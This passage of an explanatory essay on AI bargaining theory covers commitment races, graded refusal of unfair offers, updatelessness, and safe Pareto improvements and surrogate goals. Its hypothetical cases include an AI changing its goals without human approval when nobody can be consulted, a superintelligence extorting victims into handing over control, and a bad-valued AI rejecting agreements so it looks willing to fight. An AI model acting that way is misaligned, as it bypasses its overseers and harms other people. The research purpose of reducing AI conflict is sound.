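An unfair choice is also harder to define when the proposer has more than two options. Hinz, Nicklisch and Sommer (2024), in *Reciprocity models revisited*, tested Falk and Fischbacher's approach in twelve games with almost 500 people online. The approach predicted refusals well when the proposer had two possible offers, but poorly when he had four. In the model, a single fair alternative can make every less generous offer count as fully intentional, so intention alone can't separate a slightly selfish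 choice from a very selfish one. The ordinary $10 game has nine possible offers, so results from two-option games may not show how people would judge a proposer in that game.

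## When both sides use the same argument

A responder who uses graded refusal treats a $1 offer the same way whether or not the proposer has bound himself to make it. This gains her nothing once the offer has arrived, but proposers who expect it have no reason to bind themselves. A proposer can use the same argument. If responders expect him to offer $1 whatever their policy, they gain nothing from a policy of refusing, so they accept and he keeps $9.

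A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* described this symmetry. A potential target wants her behaviour not to depend on the other side's strategy, so that the threatener's best reply is to leave her alone, and a potential threatener wants the same independence, so that the target's best reply is to give in. The commenter thought that some factors could favour the targets, such as their ability to cooperate with one another, but that others could favour the threateners.

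In the $10 game, if only the proposer adapts to the other player, he offers $5. If only the responder adapts, she takes $1. If neither adapts, he offers $1, and her graded refusal leaves him with three cents less on average than a fair offer would. That loss can deter him only if he expects it. Before learning about her, he expects to gain by committing if he thinks that more than about 0.7% of responders give in to commitments.

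### Two ways a fair policy could work

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni discusses the common suggestion that agents should commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. This "Fair Policy" could end serious conflict if nearly every agent adopted it, or if those who didn't responded to it by making fair demands. DiGiovanni doubts that either would happen, even if all the agents who want a fair division agree on what is fair.

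Agents that must commit before they can communicate would probably all adopt the policy only if they reasoned alike and each understood that its own choice settled what the others chose. DiGiovanni accepts that highly capable agents may converge on the best methods for many kinds of problem. But they may face important negotiations before they become that capable. The best way to bargain also depends on the other bargainers, so an agent that has mostly met pushovers may learn to demand more than one that has mostly met strict refusers.

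Sharing a decision theory wouldn't be enough either. Two updateless agents could still describe the same negotiation differently, pay attention to different evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations. Each would then have less reason to think its choice settled the other's.

The second possibility is that opponents adapt to the responder's policy. DiGiovanni asks why a responder should count on this when she refuses to adapt to theirs. The responder keeps her policy independent of her opponents' policies to avoid exploitation, and they may do the same because they expect many agents to give in to an unconditional demand.

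A commenter suggested that an agent might also show restraint because it had read its opponent's code and seen that the opponent would refuse a high demand, or because it had evidence that most agents accept only fair divisions. DiGiovanni replied that an agent committed to a high demand could use the same reasoning to expect others to notice its commitment and ask for less. Evidence that some agents have made such commitments would also make it riskier to insist on fairness with everyone.

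DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. Greedy demands are riskier than fair ones because more kinds of agent will accept a fair demand. But an agent with unusual values may have little to lose from a fight, and may reasonably gamble on the other side backing down. Threatening someone known to use graded refusal would be foolish, but the agent may have made its threat when it expected them to behave differently.

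### Two updateless players who clash

Suppose two players divide $10 by choosing at the same moment whether to insist on $9 or yield.

| | Other player yields | Other player insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | $5 each | $1, and $9 for the other |
| **Insist** | $9, and $1 for the other | Nothing for either |

If a player thinks the other will yield with probability *p*, insisting is worth 9*p* dollars on average. Yielding is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Insisting is therefore better when *p* is above 1/5.

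Now suppose both players are updateless, and each starts out believing there is a 30% chance the other will yield. Insisting is worth $2.70 on average and yielding $2.20, so both insist and get nothing. Each followed the policy that looked best beforehand, as updateless decision theory requires. If one had learned that the other would insist, and had yielded in response, she would have got $1. But if others knew she responded this way, they could insist and get $9 from her every time.

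DiGiovanni uses a version of Chicken to argue that two updateless agents that avoid reacting to each other's demands are in effect choosing simultaneously. Nothing guarantees that their initial beliefs will lead to compatible choices.

Logical decision theory can help if the players reason alike. Suppose a player thinks there is a probability *c* that the other follows the same procedure and so makes the same choice as she does. Otherwise, the other player's choice is independent of hers, and he yields with probability *p*. Yielding is then better when

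*c* > (5*p* − 1) / (5*p* + 4)

| Chance that an independent player yields | Chance of a shared procedure needed for yielding to be better |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 80% | 38% |
| 100% | 44% |

With the original 30% belief, a one-in-eleven chance (about 9%) of a shared procedure is enough to make yielding worthwhile, while a player who puts that chance at 5% still insists. So the players don't need to be certain that they think alike, or believe that nearly everyone does. But *c* has to be the chance that her decision settles his, which is a much stronger connection than similar training or following the same theory.

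### Punishing a standard of fairness

Yudkowsky argued that graded refusal, a policy of punishing unfair offers, should prevent commitment races. A commenter replied that an opponent could use the same method against the policy itself, punishing it according to how far its standard of fairness is from the opponent's own.

For example, suppose a proposer thinks the responder deserves only $3. He offers $3 to responders whose standard is $3 or less, and $1 to those with a higher standard. A responder who thinks $5 is fair and uses graded refusal averages about 55 cents. If she lowered her standard to $3, she would get $3 every time. He is trying to change her standard just as she is trying to change his offer.

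If the responder keeps her $5 standard, the attempt earns him $4.97 on average, three cents less than he would keep from a fair offer. If she lowers her standard, he keeps $7, so he gains on average if more than about one responder in 70 gives way. Refusing the $1 every time would punish him much more, but it would also waste more money in honest disagreements about fairness.

According to the commenter, each player must choose between shaping the other's incentives and responding to them. Shaping them works if the other player will adapt, while responding is safer if he won't. The right choice depends on what an agent believed about others before learning about them, so superintelligences might choose differently and clash.

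Yudkowsky denied that capable agents would treat bargaining as a contest in which the more sophisticated player gets $9. He expected them to play so that opponents gained nothing by being more sophisticated than they were, and so that they themselves gained nothing by outthinking an opponent who met a minimum standard. If an opponent did treat bargaining as such a contest, Yudkowsky would refuse every offer below $9, however sophisticated the opponent was.

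The commenter accepted that superintelligences could behave this way but saw no reason to think most would. A rule against rewarding escalation is itself a standard of fairness, for methods of bargaining instead of sums of money, and agents may disagree about it too. A young superintelligence might believe that most others were simulating it and would adapt to whatever it did, which would give it a reason to be stubborn. Refusing hurts the stubborn opponent, but it also costs the refuser the dollar she could have had.

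Yudkowsky's answer describes a stable way for capable agents to treat one another. If they all expected to be treated this way, none would gain by escalating. But it doesn't explain how agents that start with different expectations would come to share this expectation.

### The missing derivation

Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, is less confident than Yudkowsky that commitment races have a good solution, even in theory. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and others who worked on it seemed to get stuck in roughly the same place. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to generalize that reasoning into a decision theory, even an informal one.

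The case for demanding $9 showed that an updateless responder chooses graded refusal around $5 only if she has particular beliefs about proposers or adopts a standard of fairness from outside the theory.

In the discussion of Samin's post, one commenter asked for a formal version of the theory, and another replied that Yudkowsky had called this an open problem at a party about a year earlier.

Dai thought the solution might be less tidy, with every agent trying to win commitment races as cleverly as it could, or mixing racing with trade and cooperation. He worried that readers would think people already roughly knew what an AI should do and only had to make it do that.

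Kokotajlo agreed that there might be no simple rule like CDT, EDT or UDT that works well among many different agents who learn about each other and change themselves. He thought most people might do better there than the best simple rule. He suggested considering more complicated decision-makers, such as a wise and virtuous person with plenty of time and good tools, who could consult the formal theories when they were useful.

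He also described some practical safeguards. An agent could have a strong rule against letting others exploit it, and a way of recognising exploitation that it could improve over time. It could put off thinking about what hostile agents might do until it had found a good way to bargain. It could learn from history, since people have long dealt with binding oaths and with strangers who had different ideas of fairness.

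Kokotajlo is optimistic partly because bullying benefits the bully only when enough victims give in, and real agents often have evolved or learned defences against it. He also thinks that agents who understand commitment races have a reason to stop being consequentialists in his narrow sense. If they did, there would be fewer easy victims, and would-be bullies who knew this would have less reason to commit.

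Dai pointed out that people often give in to threats. Governments negotiate with terrorists, and heroes in popular films regularly yield. AIs that learned to bargain from people, or deferred to them, might do no better. Kokotajlo answered that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they loved, yet kidnapping is not a major problem, because governments suppress it. He expected AIs to argue and occasionally fight, but eventually to establish norms and a stable government.

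Dai thought exploitation could become much worse than it is now. Human exploiters need to keep their victims alive and discourage rebellion. A superintelligence could instead demand that its victims build another AI loyal to it and hand over control. Kokotajlo took this difference seriously, and commitment races remained one of his main concerns.

Another commenter doubted that a rule against exploitation would reliably protect an agent. The commenter argued that the rule deters exploiters who adapt to it, but others may have adopted a matching rule against compromise before they met the agent. Kokotajlo replied that someone who never gives in can't be exploited, because the exploiter doesn't benefit, though he acknowledged that the person who refuses can still get hurt. The commenter accepted this, but thought an exploiter might make a threat that is bad for itself because of an earlier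 commitment that had looked beneficial, so an agent could act harmfully without having made an obvious mistake.

### Soto's trade-off

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) treats commitment races as part of a general trade-off. An agent that learns more can usually make better choices, but if its choices depend on what it learns about other agents, those agents can influence it through their actions.

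Soto illustrates one side of the trade-off with a counterfactual mugging in which the predictor uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. Before calculating the digit, an agent considers even and odd equally likely, so a policy of paying looks profitable. If it calculates the digit and lets the result change its policy, it will refuse to pay when asked and lose the benefit of being an agent that pays. Yet knowing the digit could help it in other situations.

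In the game of Chicken, a driver who watched her opponent and went straight only if he swerved would never crash, but an opponent who knew this would go straight, leaving her to swerve.

Learning everything first and deciding afterwards which facts to use would not remove her trade-off, as Soto explains. If her way of deciding depends on what she has learned, her opponent can influence it, and otherwise she is ignoring the information.

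Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never has to fear information, because it reacts to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said that calling agents "scared" to learn was a simplification. The earlier self still has to choose which facts its later actions may depend on. For example, a responder who uses graded refusal lets her answer depend on the size of the offer but not on whether the proposer has committed to it. Agents with different starting beliefs may choose differently.

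Greater intelligence may not solve the problem. As an AI improves at Go, it becomes more likely to beat a person but no more likely to beat a copy of itself. Soto thinks bargaining is like playing the copy, because cleverer agents find better ways both to cooperate and to take a little more for themselves.

One commenter proposed that agents should use anything they work out by thinking, but remain updateless about what they observe. Agents following this rule would never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto was willing to follow it if almost everyone else did, but saw no guarantee that other agents would give up the advantages of ignoring some of their own conclusions. The commenter was prepared to lose some value in exchange for a simpler theory.

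It is also unclear whether competition would favour updateless agents. Soto compares them to gamblers who bet everything on the option with the highest average return. They win a lot when they are right about their opponents, but may not last as long as more cautious agents. But agents that always adapt may lose most of their resources to exploiters. Soto thinks it unlikely (below 50%) that most superintelligences will settle on the same degree of updatelessness or easily avoid commitment races.

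### Open-minded updatelessness

An agent that commits early may also overlook something important. Suppose the predictor in the counterfactual mugging comes back a week later and asks for another $100, citing the same coin toss. A strictly updateless player still gives tails a probability of one half, so she pays again, and would keep paying every week. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a LessWrong reference page, describes updateless decision theory as working well in clearly defined problems but, in some senses, failing to learn.

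In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose a partial remedy for agents that think of a possibility they had never considered. An open-minded agent asks what probability it should have given the new possibility at the start. It then follows the policy that would have looked best with that probability included, whereas a closed-minded agent keeps to its plan.

Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor who foresees her policy. If she would go straight whatever he does, a normal predictor swerves and she gets 0. If she swerves when he goes straight, she gets −1, and if they crash she gets −10. At first Alice thinks all predictors are normal, so she plans to go straight. Then she sees her opponent going straight and realises that some predictors may be "crazy" and never swerve.

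Let *p* be the probability that Alice should have assigned at the start to the predictor being crazy. Always going straight is worth −10*p* on average, because she crashes into the crazy predictors. Swerving when the other goes straight is worth −1, because normal predictors foresee it and go straight too. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves if *p* is above 10%.

A responder in the $10 game could face the same question if she had never thought about rocks. If her only choices are to always refuse $1 or to accept everything, refusing is better when more than a fifth of proposers respond to her policy. After seeing a $1 offer, an open-minded responder would accept it only if she should have expected more than four proposers in five to be rocks. Unlike someone who updates on the offer, she doesn't raise that estimate after seeing it.

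Normal predictors can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. If they know that she would swerve after thinking of crazy predictors, they can drive straight to make her think of them. She could prevent this by refusing to revise her plan whenever a revision would make her exploitable. But she would then crash into crazy predictors even if she concluded that they were common enough to justify swerving.

Macé and colleagues show that an open-minded agent can't always follow the policy that is best by its revised beliefs and also avoid this kind of exploitation. They prefer the version that follows that policy. They leave open how an agent should choose its starting probabilities, how it should treat mathematical facts it hasn't yet worked out, and when it would want to become closed-minded. It might want to because other agents can simulate a fixed policy more easily, which makes the policy a more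 effective commitment.

Open-mindedness could help an AI that had adopted one standard of fairness only because it had never thought of another. DiGiovanni points out that it doesn't help agents who have considered all the possibilities and still disagree about the probabilities. Both players in the $9 game, for example, knew that the other might insist, and gave this a probability of 70%.

### Making a clash less costly

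Players who can't agree on a fair division may still agree to reduce the damage done if neither gives way. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed this idea in 2022 as "safe Pareto improvements". A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if this holds however the players would otherwise have bargained.

In the $9 game, each player first decides whether to insist or yield, assuming that both will get nothing if both insist. They also agree that if both do insist, each will take $1 and they will throw away the remaining $8. Then they act on their original decisions.

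| Original choices | Without the agreement | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both yield | $5 each | $5 each |
| One insists | $9 and $1 | $9 and $1 |
| Both insist | Nothing for either | $1 each |

Nobody does worse in any row, and the two players with 30% beliefs now get $1 each instead of nothing. They don't have to decide who was right to insist, or even agree that $5 is fair.

The improvement depends on the players keeping their original choices. Suppose each thinks the other is only 10% likely to yield. Without the agreement, yielding is worth $1.40 and insisting 90 cents, so both yield and get $5 each. With the agreement, insisting is worth $1.80. If they choose again with this in mind, both insist and get $1 each, so an agreement meant to protect them from a clash causes one and leaves each player $4 worse off.

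In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni describes the general method as reducing the losses from conflict while bargaining as if they were unchanged. For example, two AIs on the verge of war could simulate the war and accept the result instead of fighting. Each would make the same demands as before, so neither would lose bargaining power.

Another method is to give an AI a surrogate goal, something its owner doesn't otherwise care about but which the AI protects as if it mattered. An extorter can then threaten the surrogate instead of something the owner values. If the AI gives in to these threats as often as it would have to ordinary ones, the extorter gains about as much as before, and the owner loses much less if the extorter carries out a threat.

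*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) compares four methods for giving language models surrogate goals. Additional training and a three-step procedure for handling threats were about equally good at making the model respond to threats against the surrogate goal as it would to ordinary threats. A method also has to leave the model's behaviour unchanged when nobody is threatening the surrogate goal.

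Other researchers have studied which changes to a game are safe when nobody can predict how people will play it. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), a friend of Alice and Bob must decide which of two games the pair will play tomorrow. Either game may have several equilibria, so the friend can't simply compare the expected results.

One solution assumes that people play games with the same strategic structure in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) defines a safe Pareto improvement by matching the outcomes of the old game with those of the new one. Everyone must do at least as well in each new outcome as in the old outcome it matches, and at least one possible outcome must be strictly better. If the players choose afresh, the $1 agreement doesn't qualify, because it changes their reasons for insisting.

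*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses "token games" to preserve the original structure. The players first commit to real actions that depend on the result of a token game, then play it with moves that mean nothing in themselves. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players destroy value, pay each other, or make insurance-like contracts with an outsider. In their experiments, these methods substantially outperformed earlier ones.

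### Why a player might refuse to take part

One side may reject an agreement even if it would be better for everyone. DiGiovanni gives the example of "Friendly", an AI with good values, and "Clippy", one with bad values. They could use Yudkowsky's procedure of offering each other successively worse bargains until they find one that both accept. But Clippy doesn't mind conflict very much, and is confident that Friendly would back down without the procedure. Clippy also worries that if it agrees to the procedure, Friendly will have less to fear from a clash and will demand more, so it refuses.

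The same problem arises with the $1 agreement. Suppose Clippy plans to insist and thinks that Friendly would yield 90% of the time without an agreement. Clippy expects $8.10 on average. If Friendly's behaviour stays the same, joining the agreement raises this to $8.20, because a clash now pays Clippy $1. But if joining lowers the chance that Friendly yields to below 88.75%, Clippy does better by staying out. If Friendly always insists once it has an agreement, Clippy gets only $1.

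Friendly could promise that Clippy's joining would not lead it to demand more, but this would be difficult to prove. Clippy would have to know what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had refused, which is harder to check than a promise about what Friendly will do now.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study players who choose computer programs that can read each other's code, and propose adding a renegotiation step. Each program first works out what it would normally do. If the results clash and the other program can also renegotiate, both programs propose less wasteful outcomes and adopt one they agree on. If the other program can't renegotiate, the original result stands.

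They also identify conditions under which each player has an incentive to choose such a program. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* summarises the main result: if all the players use these programs, each gets at least as much as in the trade they like least. In the $9 game, that minimum is the $1 a player gets by yielding.

The result doesn't determine what agents should demand, and it allows a lot of waste. Two players who would each get $5 from a fair split may still end up with $1 each. But it could prevent much worse losses in a war, where giving in completely might be far better than fighting.

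In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing severe conflict between AIs, published DiGiovanni's agenda, which examines the assumptions behind this result. The concern is that two AIs might each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource before either could verify what the other had done. DiGiovanni expects AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but thinks the AIs or their developers could accidentally rule these improvements out.

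The 2024 result assumes that players commit independently of each other, so it doesn't yet cover a player who announces a commitment first to influence the others. It also assumes that players can verify how each other's programs would have behaved in different circumstances. Finally, it assumes that a player who offers a better fallback only to opponents who don't take advantage of it doesn't expect those who stay out of the agreement to bargain harder because of the offer. DiGiovanni reports that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, so opponents can exploit it.

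Players who all want an agreement may still disagree about which one. Any division of the $10 is at least as good for both players as a clash that leaves them with nothing. If one player proposes replacing the clash with $9 for herself and $1 for the other, and the other proposes the reverse, they are back to their original dispute. The 2024 result avoids this under its assumptions, but the problem remains when players insist on different kinds of agreement.

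In the agenda, DiGiovanni also asks what it means for an agreement not to raise anyone's demands. One test is whether an agent demands the same amount whether or not the other side joins. A stricter test is whether it demands what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that the other side wouldn't join. An agent that always demands 60% passes the first test but fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% with that knowledge. DiGiovanni hasn't settled which test matters, but failing the second could make conflict more likely with agents that never join.

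A later item on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page adds that joining or staying out of an agreement can affect how aggressive an agent appears. Clippy might refuse to join partly to look willing to fight.

The Center plans to test whether current AI models make commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, and to study how developers could avoid the same mistake. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could approve, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult anyone.

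DiGiovanni thinks that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. An AI that already has a surrogate goal when it chooses its demands still has something to lose, because it cares about the surrogate. If it chooses its demands first, knowing that others will later threaten only the surrogate, it may demand more.
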